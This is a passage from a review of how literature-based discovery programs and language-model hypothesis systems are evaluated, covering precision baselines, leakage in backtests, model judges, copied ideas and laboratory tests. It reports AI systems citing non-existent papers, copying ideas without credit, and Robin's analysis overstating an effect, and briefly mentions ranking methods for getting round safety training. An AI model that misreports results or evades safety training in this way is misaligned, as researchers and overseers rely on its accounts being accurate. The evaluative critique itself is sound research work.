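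Preiss and Stevenson's key should be cleaner, because SemRep looks for a stated relation between two terms rather than just their appearance in the same abstract. But SemRep still leaves many true statements out of the key and puts some false ones in. Henry and McInnes cite a recall of 55% to 70% for it, and a precision that ranges from 73% to 96% depending on the type of relation.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt call the measured precision a lower bound because some unmatched proposals will become discoveries later. This is right only if every match is a real discovery. If many matches are trivial, the share of proposals that are both true and worth knowing could be higher or lower than the measured precision. For this reason, Yetisgen-Yildiz (2006) had planned a second check in *LitLinker*, in which a medical researcher would rate the usefulness of each proposal on a five-point scale.

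The choice of answer key can decide which of two systems looks better. *Avoiding background knowledge* (Preiss, 2023) compared two versions of a system on papers about COVID-19. One used every relation in the abstracts and made 11.7 million proposals. The other used only relations that a language model had classified as a paper's new contribution, and made 12,512. The larger list was more precise when measured against everything in later PubMed abstracts, at 0.777% against 0.408%. But that key includes background knowledge, such as a link between "at home" and "cancer patient". When Preiss used a key made only of new contributions, the shorter list was ten times as precise, at 0.040% against 0.004%.

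Her argument against rewarding background knowledge is convincing, but the tenfold gain is weak evidence for her filter. A precision of 0.040% on 12,512 proposals is about five matches. The classifier that filtered the proposals also selected the relations in the key, so the proposals it kept were likely to match the key.

The 2015 study by Preiss and colleagues contains an even larger difference for a single list. One of their methods used grammatical analysis to decide which terms were related, and it proposed 74 million links. Its precision was about 1.2% against a key containing every relation that any of three extraction programs had found, and about 0.004% against a key limited to relations that all three had found. The stricter key was probably more accurate, but it had only 4,106 pairs, so the proposals had far fewer pairs to match.

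### How much better than random pairing?

A precision of 0.05% could still be impressive if random pairs did much worse, and Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt recommend making this comparison. If *n* of the *m* candidates are in the answer key and a program selects *k* candidates, picking *k* at random would give *k* × *n* / *m* matches on average. They use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate how likely the program's result would be by luck. With hundreds of thousands of matches, however, even a small improvement on random picking is almost impossible to get by luck, so the size of the improvement is more informative.

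Preiss and Stevenson do not report a random baseline or say how many terms were eligible for pairing. The figures in the next table were calculated for this report from the published totals for the list of 1,049,250,170 proposals, using three possible numbers of terms.

| Eligible terms | Possible pairs | Matches expected at random | Actual matches (526,363) compared with random | False-positive rate |
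|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94,264 | 4.4 billion | 282,000 | 1.9 times | 24% |
| 188,528 | 17.8 billion | 70,500 | 7.5 times | 5.9% |
| 484,924 | 117.6 billion | 10,700 | 49 times | 0.9% |

Dividing the total number of proposals by the average per term gives 94,264. If the average counts each pair once for each of its two terms, as the averages in the 2015 study do, the number of terms doubles to 188,528. The largest figure, 484,924, is the number of distinct concepts that SemRep found anywhere in Medline, after merging synonyms. (Subtracting the pairs that were already linked would barely change the results, because SemRep had extracted only 70 million relations in total, many of them repeats.)

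With the same proposals and matches, the program did between two and fifty times as well as random pairing, depending on the baseline. The fiftyfold figure overstates its advantage because many of the 484,924 concepts are so rare that few new links to them were likely to be published. Including them lowers the success rate of random pairing without improving the program's, so a program could beat that baseline simply by preferring popular terms. A fairer comparison would use random pairs of terms as common as those in the proposals, but Preiss and Stevenson's totals are not enough to calculate it.

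The best filter is about three times as precise as merging synonyms alone, so its gain over the same baselines would be about sixfold to 160-fold. Part of that gain also comes from removing whole categories of term. The longer chains did worse than random pairing whichever number of terms is used. Even with 484,924 terms, a random pair has about one chance in 98,500 of being in the key, compared with one in 338,000 for the additional proposals from the longer chains.

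### Why the field has no single false-positive rate

The last column of the table counts every proposal missing from the key as wrong. On that assumption, the false-positive rate is 24% or 0.9%, depending only on the number of unproposed pairs. Adding rare terms that the program ignores lowers the rate, because all of their pairs count as correct rejections, but the user still gets the same list of proposals.

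Even with an agreed number of terms, the false-positive rate would change with the definition of a link, the filter, the length of the follow-up period and the point at which the user stops reading, so any rate quoted for literature-based discovery in general reflects one set of choices. Many proposals are unconfirmed rather than wrong, so these tests measure the share of unpublished links that a program accepts. Measuring the true false-positive rate would require knowing which links are false, and hardly anyone tries to establish that for pairs like premenstrual symptoms and leishmaniasis. None of these figures carries over to alignment research, which also has no index comparable to Medline from which to build a key.

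### Good ranking scores with low precision

Some papers report scores around 0.9 for the same kind of system. These scores are usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Henry and McInnes compared several ranking methods on a test set from Sybrandt and colleagues. The set mixed 1,448 pairs of terms from highly cited later papers with 1,448 random pairs that no paper had linked. Counting linking terms, one of the simplest methods, scored 0.909. But half the pairs in this set were true. Henry and McInnes also built a more realistic set by pairing 200 starting terms with every other term in the vocabulary, and it had about nine true pairs for every 10,000 false ones.

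The hypothetical system described earlier, which accepted 80% of the correct links and 10% of the wrong ones, could have an AUROC of about 0.9. Its precision was 89% when half the candidates were correct. With nine true pairs and 10,000 false ones, it would accept about seven true pairs and 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 0.7%. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

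The balanced set was also easier than it should have been, because a method could do well just by favouring common terms. In the highly cited pairs, the first term appeared about 987,000 times on average in the earlier literature, compared with about 83,000 times in the random pairs. Henry and McInnes also found that the terms in over half of the supposedly new pairs had already appeared together in Medline before the cut-off.

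Precision near the top matters most to someone using a ranked list. On the realistic set, counting linking terms was the only method that reached high precision there. It had also done best in Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's comparison of ranking methods, *A new evaluation methodology for literature-based discovery systems* (2009). But both tests counted any two terms that later appeared together as a discovery. Common terms have many linking terms and are also the most likely to appear together by accident, so Henry and McInnes suspect that the method's advantage may come from this definition of a discovery.

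### Is the field "built on sand"?

Moreau thinks it is, because LBD lacks an adequate test. He compares replication on a handful of discoveries to a clinical study of a few patients, which nobody would accept as conclusive. He blames journals for accepting a weak test whenever an earlier paper in a respected journal has used it. He also thinks better statistics would not be enough. Researchers define a task by how they evaluate it, and in his view the field has worked out how to do LBD without being clear about what LBD does.

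For now, he wants journals to insist on time slicing, despite its faults, and then to raise the standard gradually. In the longer term he wants large, hand-labelled sets of candidate discoveries, probably with separate sets for different domains, since biologists and social scientists may disagree about what a discovery is. Several people could label each candidate, and the share who accept it would be an estimate of how likely it is to be a discovery. He suggests competitions, like those in machine translation, to get researchers to take part.

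Labels of this kind would rule out the link between Ebola and burnout, which no expert would accept. They would be less useful against plausible but false links. For example, before the large trial, experts might well have accepted that oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease. Moreau's criticism of the evidence is still sound, because neither replicating fewer than ten cases nor matching an answer key full of accidental pairs can establish that a system works in general. However, the weakness of these tests does not show that the systems are useless.

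Defenders of these systems can reply that a specialist would start from one term, filter the results and read the best-ranked ones, not a billion proposals. Preiss and Stevenson argue that the number of proposals for a single term can be manageable, and their best filter reduces the average from 34,986 to 2,232. At a precision of 0.16%, though, a list of 2,232 would contain three or four links that someone published in the following ten years. Preiss and Stevenson also point out that editors added almost 30 million relations to the main medical thesaurus between 2005 and 2015. They multiply this by four, without explaining why, to get a total close to their 131 million proposals. Even so, the proposals and the added relations may not overlap at all.

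Pyysalo and colleagues have better evidence, from examining 100 of their system's suggestions by hand. They decided against time slicing because it could not separate accidental mentions from biologically meaningful ones. For each of the five cancer discoveries, they took ten suggestions from open search and ten from closed search, mostly ones ranked above the known answer. In open search, 17 of the 50 suggestions were potential new connections, and the most common mistake was proposing a link that specialists already knew. In closed search, 22 of the 50 were plausible intermediate steps.

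The figures of a third and 0.16% measure different things. Pyysalo and colleagues counted links that looked worth considering, and most of those could still be false. Their sample also came from only five topics in one field. Still, their result suggests that a specialist with a well-ranked list would not have to read far to find something of interest.

Narrowing the question may help further. Henry and McInnes report from early collaborations that researchers often know what kind of connection they want, such as how a drug affects a class of diseases through a few known metabolites. Searching only for that kind of connection leaves far fewer candidates and probably a higher base rate. Filtering by type of term alone is too crude. When Preiss and Stevenson limited the search to drugs, genes and a few other categories, precision was only 0.08%.

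The usefulness of these systems therefore depends on the person reading the list. A specialist can reject "set of teeth" in a second and skip the links that everyone knows, so a list that is two-thirds useless may still be worth an afternoon. An AI agent that ran an experiment on every proposal would need a lot of time and compute to get through the same list, unless it could first sort the proposals as the specialist does.

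## Tests of language models as sources and judges of hypotheses

Language models can do some of the sorting that the older programs left to specialists. A model would probably not connect fish oil with Raynaud's through an irrelevant shared term such as "set of teeth", and it can describe a mechanism instead of listing shared terms. Many of the models' predictions agree with later papers, but few papers have tested the most novel predictions, and the novel predictions that were tested did worse. Models have been less reliable at rejecting false hypotheses, and experts' ratings of untried ideas have poorly predicted how the ideas turn out.

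### How a language model combines papers

*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a biomedical system that uses several language-model agents to write and refine hypotheses. The user enters a topic, such as the role of the gene GPR153 in damaged blood vessels. One agent searches PubMed and summarises the results, and another looks up related genes, drugs and diseases in a knowledge graph. A third uses both to write hypotheses, for example that GPR153 increases inflammation through a particular signalling pathway. A fourth gives each hypothesis separate scores out of five for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. Other agents then look for evidence on the weak points and rewrite the hypothesis, in up to three rounds.

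Other systems generate far more ideas than they keep. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used one such system in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, and Gupta and Pruthi (2025) describe its steps in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes about 4,000 short ideas based on retrieved papers. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 200, which the model expands into full proposals and compares in pairs in a five-round tournament. Finally, it searches for similar published papers and discards any proposal that matches one.

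A language model works with whole sentences, so it can propose a mechanism along with the direction of the effect, which the ABC model does not record. The disadvantage, as Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HypER*, is that it can be hard to trace the proposal back to evidence. They trained a small model to recognise chains of papers in which each study builds on the one before. It became much better at telling valid chains from broken ones, by 22 points on a combined measure of precision and recall. But the score for how well its hypotheses were grounded in evidence rose only from 0.305 to 0.327. (The training labels came from a larger model, which agreed with experts about 63% of the time.)

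An ABC program lists every pair that satisfies its rule, so a researcher can count what it proposed and what it missed. A language model skips most possible combinations without recording them. Its output is shorter and easier to read, but researchers cannot tell how many good links it skipped, or which proposals came from the papers it retrieved and which from its training data.

### Leakage

That second source makes time slicing much harder. A program that counts shared terms in papers up to 2005 has no access to anything published later, but a language model trained in 2025 may have learned about a discovery from 2024 even if a researcher gives it only papers from 2023. It can then "predict" the discovery from memory. This problem, called leakage, can occur even if the model has never seen the test question, because reviews, news reports and later papers all contain traces of the answer.

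Telling the model to ignore what came later does not solve the problem, because language models cannot reliably tell which parts of their knowledge date from after the cut-off (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). A sound backtest (a test that treats past events as if they were still in the future) therefore needs discoveries published after the model's training data ends.

Even a faint memory can distort the results. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calculates the effect for forecasts scored by squared error. Suppose a model without leakage would give a 60% chance to a hypothesis that turns out to be true. Its error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 80%, the error falls to 0.04. This reduction is three quarters of what perfect memory would achieve. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w*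 of the way to the right answer removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the error. The formula assumes that the leaked information moves the forecast in the right direction.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known after each model's cut-off. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers. This is because models have more information about the period just after their cut-off than about later months. Zhang and Stadie prove that this legitimate advantage cannot be separated from leakage using scores alone, but can be with an outside reference, such as a second model known not to have seen the answers. Using such references,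 they found no significant leakage at the tested cut-offs in five models that had looked suspicious, so a suspicious gap alone does not justify discarding a backtest.

The cut-off dates are only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or using only events after the model's release. It also reports leakage through search engines. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The pages may have been old, but their ranking probably reflected later interest.

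The choice of test questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone who knows that the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Hypotheses taken from published discoveries contain a similar hint, because each one concerns a topic on which somebody found something.

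### What the backtests found

In the first of two tests of BioDisco, Ke and colleagues gave it the background to 134 biomedical findings published in August 2023 and compared its hypotheses with the published ones. The language model's training data ended in September 2021 and the literature search stopped at December 2022, which leaves a reasonable gap before the findings were published. The median similarity in meaning between BioDisco's hypotheses and the published ones was 0.68, compared with 0.34 for pairs of published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

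This is weak evidence of discovery. BioDisco already had the topic, and two hypotheses about the same gene and disease will resemble each other even if one is true and the other false. A better comparison would have used false hypotheses on the same topics.

The second test used 300 pairs of genes, chemicals and diseases from papers published after 2024, and limited BioDisco's search to earlier literature. BioDisco wrote a hypothesis about each pair, and a classifier decided whether the hypothesis implied a positive or a negative relationship. The implied direction was correct for 90% of the chemical–gene pairs, 82% of the disease–gene pairs and 83% of the gene–gene pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time if both directions were equally common. BioDisco can therefore often supply the direction that the ABC model leaves out.

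But Ke and colleagues removed all pairs labelled "no relation", because they designed BioDisco to propose relationships, not to rule them out. The result therefore applies to closed discovery between two terms already known to be related. It does not show how often the system would invent a relationship where none exists, which someone searching millions of unrelated pairs would need to know.

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger backtest. Its system, Theorizer, reads up to 100 papers on a question about AI and writes general "laws" with the conditions under which each should hold. Theorizer used GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, and papers up to June 2025. Another model derived about five predictions from each law and searched papers from July to December 2025 for tests of them.

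Jansen and colleagues calculated precision only from predictions that a later paper had supported or contradicted, whereas most time slicing counts untested predictions as wrong. They also compared laws the model wrote from papers with laws it wrote from memory alone, and compared the effects of instructing it to be accurate and instructing it to be novel.

| Instruction and source | Laws with at least one test | Precision among tested predictions | Model's own estimate |
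|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 45% | 88% | 79% |
| Accurate, from papers | 51% | 90% | 83% |
| Novel, from memory | 4% | 34% | 67% |
| Novel, from papers | 16% | 61% | 76% |

Reading the literature made little difference to the precision of the accurate laws but nearly doubled that of the novel ones. However, the precision figures for novel laws are based on only 34 laws from memory and 121 from papers. Most of the novel laws remain unconfirmed. About 10% of the laws in the last row would be correct if every untested one were false, and about 94% if every untested one were true.

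The 90% figure is also less impressive than it looks. In a sample of 100 accurate laws from papers, only 36% described an effect that was new compared with the papers the system had retrieved, against 90% of the novel laws, so an accurate law can come close to restating what is known. Jansen and colleagues also point out that researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Published papers are therefore more likely to support than contradict a prediction that a method improves performance. A language model judged what counted as support, so lenient judgments would raise the figures.

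This is still better evidence than there is for the older systems, because the laws are specific and each test required a paper with a suitable comparison. It is also closer to alignment, since the papers come from AI research. The results suggest that a language model can recombine AI papers into correct predictions, but that it is less reliable when asked for novel ones. The model's confidence did little to indicate this, since it implied that 76% of the novel predictions from papers would hold, and only 61% of those tested did.

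### Language models as judges

If a model proposes thousands of hypotheses, it would be convenient for another model to pick the good ones. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as the judge in a benchmark of 988 cases from science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations. For each case, Zhong and colleagues took a finished document, such as a research paper, and removed its conclusions, leaving the facts an investigator might have started with. Fifteen models wrote hypotheses from those facts, and a separate model compared the hypotheses in pairs. Zhong and colleagues checked the case materials for leaked conclusions, and experts passed 92% of the 60 cases they examined. These checks don't establish whether the 15 models had seen the conclusions in training.

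The comparison also included the original document's hypotheses anonymously. They ranked fourth overall, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.4, but sixth in biomedicine and ninth in social science. So the judge often preferred a model's idea to the one the researchers had pursued. The judge compared qualities such as insight and evidence, and nobody tested the hypotheses, so the models' ideas may have been better or only more persuasively explained.

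Experts also compared 1,500 pairs of answers, and their ranking of the models closely matched the judge's, with a Kendall correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. In biomedicine the correlation was only 0.53, so experts and the judge disagreed on the order of roughly one pair of models in four. High agreement supports using the judge as a cheap substitute for expert opinion, but experts can also be wrong about an untested hypothesis. Marks out of five were almost useless for choosing between answers, since at least 95% of them in the scientific fields were 4 or higher.

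*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on 17 hypotheses, each stating that one medical condition causes another. Four clinicians had accepted 11 of the hypotheses and rejected six. Most of the models accepted all 11 true ones (a recall of 1.0), but each model rejected only one to three of the six false ones (a specificity of 0.17 to 0.50).

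Such a judge would help little with a long list of candidates. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate links, 50 were correct. A judge with perfect recall and a specificity of 0.50 would accept all 50 along with 475 wrong ones, for a precision of about 10%. With a specificity of 0.17, precision would be about 6%, barely above the 5% base rate.

Six false hypotheses are far too few to measure specificity well. The 95% confidence interval is under 1% to 64% for a model that rejected one of the six, and 12% to 88% for a model that rejected three. The instructions may also have encouraged agreement, because each model was told to imagine being a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". A neutral question, or a request for the best objection, might have produced more rejections. The clinicians' verdicts are also informed opinions rather than trial results.

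The models are also old, and include GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025. Some had no access to a search engine, which helps explain why so many of the papers they cited did not exist. Mistral named no real paper in 46 attempts, and the best model, Gemini Pro, named 28 in 48. Current models that can open and check a paper probably cite real ones more often. They may not, however, be better at rejecting plausible but false hypotheses, because a real paper can report a misleading association.

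Part of the problem may be how people ask models for a judgement. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) compared two ways of asking, using 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines, each with its real hypothesis and 15 alternatives. When asked to rank the most plausible hypotheses, GPT-5 put the real one first for 16.6% of the papers, while random picking would do so for 6.25%.

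The other method uses the probability a language model assigns to each successive word or part of a word in a text, so the model doesn't need to be asked a question. Rajwal and colleagues gave seven smaller models the background and research question, then measured how probable each of the 16 hypotheses was as a continuation. The usual score is the average of −log *p* over the words of the hypothesis, where *p* is the probability of each word given everything before it, and the hypothesis with the lowest average ranks first. This scoring ranked the real hypothesis first for 33% of the papers, about twice as often as GPT-5 did.

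The method may partly be detecting good writing, since experts wrote the real hypotheses, which could read more naturally than the alternatives. The best single result, 53%, came from the smallest model, which has only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and is unlikely to understand 12 sciences better than the larger models. It was also the best of 14 combinations of model and scoring rule, so some of its lead is probably luck. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because that model's training data ended before the papers appeared. Rajwal and colleagues tried GPT-5 with only one set of instructions, and better instructions or newer models could improve the results.

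### Expert opinion and copied ideas

In a 2024 trial, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. Some wrote new research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. At the time, this was the best evidence that a language model could produce ideas that experts take seriously, and the blinding guarded against reviewers favouring one side.

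A reviewer may call an idea novel only because they don't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi therefore asked 13 experts to assume that model-written research was copied and to look for the source. Of the 50 documents the experts examined, 36 were new proposals made with the code from the 2024 trial, and the rest were examples that developers had published to show what their systems could do.

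The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) copied existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of the documents). One was a showcase proposal from the 2024 trial, whose reviewers had missed the overlap. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to a "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper.

Asking experts to presume copying could make them find too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more. For the 24%, the original authors confirmed the copying, which is a good answer to this objection. But nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way, so the study does not show that models copy more than people do.

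The 24% also covers two kinds of document. Seven of the 12 matched the method of one or two earlier papers step by step, and these are clearly not discoveries. The other five took much of their method from two or three papers without credit. That is bad practice, but LBD is also meant to combine pieces of separate papers, so some of those five could contain a new link. The scoring did not distinguish new combinations from old ones.

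Software was poor at finding the copies. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When shown a proposal and its source side by side, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, the figures fell to 69% and 51% respectively. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it was tried on. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so these figures measure recall, not how often the models would wrongly flag an original proposal. The models mostly had trouble finding the right paper, and newer models with better search may well do better.

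### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

An original idea can still fail when tested. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 trial, 24 generated by the model and 19 written by people. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea within it, without knowing its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing the source of the ideas. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

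| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Model ideas before | Model ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Before the experiments, reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some wrote that they had assumed it would when scoring it. Afterwards they could see the results, and also noticed weak comparisons and high costs they had overlooked in the proposals.

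Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers had made the model's ideas worse while carrying them out. Reviewers rated the two groups as equally faithful to the original proposals. In six of the model's ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluators with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

The final scores leave it uncertain whether the model's ideas were worse than the human ones. Human ideas score significantly higher on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project are not independent. With one average score per idea, none of the differences in final scores is significant. The larger drop in scores for the model's ideas is well supported.

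Both trials covered only new prompting methods, which are ways of wording or structuring a model's instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old. Stronger models may propose ideas that hold up better in testing, and they could try out an idea before recommending it. The finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date. Their scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the model's ideas that they found more exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterward. A high rating from experts who have only read a proposal is therefore weak evidence that it will work, whichever model wrote it.

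### Predicting which experiment will work

A judge might do better if it learned from results instead of ratings. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models (2025)* has the judge predict which of two ideas, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, will score higher on a set of benchmarks. Someone can check the prediction by running both, so the right answer does not depend on anyone's taste.

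*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports progress on a similar task, using more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models. Giving a model the records of earlier experiments from the same project raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the real results by 0.27. Records from other projects also helped, in one case producing a 78% reduction in the loss from choosing an experiment that was less than the best available. Adding records could improve the ranking more than switching models or giving the model more time to reason.

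This is a more promising way to sort proposals than asking a model whether a hypothesis sounds true, but it works only where experiments have a measurable result and somebody has kept the records. Published papers are a poor substitute for these records because they omit many of the failures that could teach a judge what to reject.

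## Machine-made hypotheses tested in the laboratory, the clinic and mathematics

Some machine-made hypotheses have passed tests that nobody had run when the machine proposed them. In biomedicine only a handful have done so, people chose which hypotheses to test, and most of the tests used cells in a dish. In mathematics, AI models have settled hundreds of open problems since late 2025, although the answers in the first widely publicised batch were already in print.

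### CoPub Discovery

CoPub Discovery was an ABC program from Radboud University in Nijmegen and the drug company Schering-Plough. In *Literature Mining for the Discovery of Hidden Connections*, Frijters, van Vugt and colleagues (2010) first ran it on abstracts published before 2000. They took pairs of terms that had never shared an abstract but had at least five linking terms. They counted a pair as true if both terms appeared together in at least three abstracts between 2000 and May 2007, and more often than chance would predict. The program ranked true pairs above the others better than chance at every setting they tried. They then set the cut-off for a significant proposal at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. Even at that rate, many of the proposals could be false if true pairs are rare among the candidates.

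Frijters and colleagues put more weight on timing. The true pairs appeared in print an average of 6.5 years after the average date of the papers that connected them, and the researchers take this gap as a sign of how much sooner the program could have proposed the pairs. The gap may be an overestimate. If the papers linking A to B date from 1980 and those linking B to C from 1996, the average date is 1988, but no program could have made the connection before 1996.

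They also tested two proposals in the laboratory. The program listed drugs that might affect cell proliferation, and from the top five they picked dephostatin and damnacanthal. At concentrations of a few micromoles per litre, both drugs stopped human immune cells from multiplying but did not kill them.

Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 100%. Both compounds block enzymes that carry growth signals in cells, so a pharmacologist might have guessed the result. Frijters and colleagues tested no randomly chosen drugs for comparison. One of the two results may not have been a discovery, because an earlier paper had shown that dephostatin slows the growth of a line of leukaemia cells. The program treated the link as new because that paper's abstract did not contain the words "cell proliferation".

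### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Baricitinib has been through much larger trials than any of Swanson's proposals. In February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues at the London company BenevolentAI suggested in a letter to *The Lancet* that the arthritis drug could treat COVID-19. They had searched the company's knowledge graph for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of lung cells. There they found AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in viruses and other material. The graph contained 378 compounds that block AAK1, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the enzyme strongly.

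The software reduced a very large search to a short list, and researchers with pharmacological training decided what to look for and which drug to recommend. Some of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects, while baricitinib is fairly well tolerated and reaches a useful concentration in the blood at ordinary doses.

Three large randomised trials followed, and together they firmly established a modest benefit. In ACTT-2, with 1,033 hospital patients, adding baricitinib to the antiviral remdesivir cut the median recovery time from eight days to seven. COV-BARRIER, with 1,525 patients, missed its main target of preventing the disease from getting worse, but 8% of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. The British RECOVERY trial was the largest, with 8,156 patients, most of whom were also taking steroids, and 12% died with baricitinib compared with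 14% without it.

Baricitinib may not work for the reason given in the letter. It also calms the immune system by blocking enzymes called Janus kinases, which is why doctors prescribe it for arthritis. Steroids reduce deaths from severe COVID-19 by damping inflammation, and other Janus kinase inhibitors appear to help too, so most of baricitinib's benefit probably also comes from damping inflammation. As with fish oil and Raynaud's, the trials support the link between the drug and the disease but don't confirm the linking term. Somebody might also have tried this class of drug without the graph, since doctors in Wuhan began a small trial of another Janus kinase inhibitor, ruxolitinib, in the same month as the letter.

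### Google's Co-Scientist

Newer systems write the hypothesis and the argument for it. In Co-Scientist, several agents built on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rewrite the winners. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on leukaemia, liver disease and bacterial genetics.

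For acute myeloid leukaemia, Gottweis and colleagues had the system search a list of 2,300 approved drugs and showed its 30 highest-ranked candidates to cancer specialists, who picked five. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells. These candidates already had some evidence supporting them. In a second round, they asked the system for drugs that nobody had tried against the disease, even in preclinical work. Experts took the top three, and one, KIRA6, was active.

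| Task | Shortlist | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, earlier evidence allowed | 30 drugs | Specialists chose five | Three of five active |
| Leukaemia, no earlier evidence | A ranked list | Experts took the top three | One of three active |
| Liver fibrosis | 15 proposals | Experts chose three | Two of three active |

Describing KIRA6 as "active" against leukaemia also needs some qualification. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against a line of normal cells, which Gottweis and colleagues present as a possible treatment window. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed five to ten times more of the drug than the normal cells did for the same effect. A drug with that profile would harm healthy cells at doses too low to harm many leukaemias.

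Binimetinib shows that cell tests are weak evidence that a drug will help patients. It inhibited three of the four leukaemia lines at very low concentrations, but an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit in patients with relapsed disease. Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed the drug for newly diagnosed patients, who might respond differently. That is possible but has not been confirmed.

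They also tested seven drug combinations on two leukaemia cell lines. A combination is synergistic if the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. Five were synergistic in one line, three in the other, and only two in both.

The liver work used small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs aimed at two of the three proposed targets reduced scarring without poisoning the tissue. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a cancer. A specialist told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring, so the result's novelty is disputed.

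The bacterial test drew the most attention. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found that a type of mobile DNA spreads among many species of bacteria by travelling in a virus-like shell and picking up tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They had not yet published this explanation. Given a little background and asked how the DNA spreads, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days.

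The answer was unpublished, so it is unlikely to have leaked to the system. However, *New Scientist* reported that the background included a 2023 paper by the same group about this DNA taking phage tails. Penadés acknowledged that the pieces were already in print and said that the system had put them together. That makes it a fair example of literature-based discovery, though it required a much smaller inferential step than the first accounts implied. The people who posed the question also knew that it had an answer.

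Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall, and it has few negative results to draw on because few are published. Gottweis and colleagues also list this as a limitation, and it affects all their claims of novelty. When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, Nature Asia noted that the leukaemia treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

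### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin to automate more of the research cycle. Robin reads papers, suggests an experiment, analyses the data that people collect and proposes the next round. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten disease mechanisms and chose to work on one of them, the reduced ability of cells behind the retina to swallow debris shed by the light-sensing cells. Robin then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might restore this ability. The researchers tested the five that Robin's language-model judge ranked highest, and followed up one called Y-27632. Robin used those results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil,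 a glaucoma treatment approved in Japan that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

Robin's own analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found an improvement, but reporting only Robin's figure would have greatly exaggerated it. Later accounts give Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, close to the human one. Ghareeb and colleagues say that the data-analysis agent relied heavily on prompts written by specialists. The cells swallowed fluorescent beads rather than the retinal debris Robin had suggested, because the beads were easier to get.

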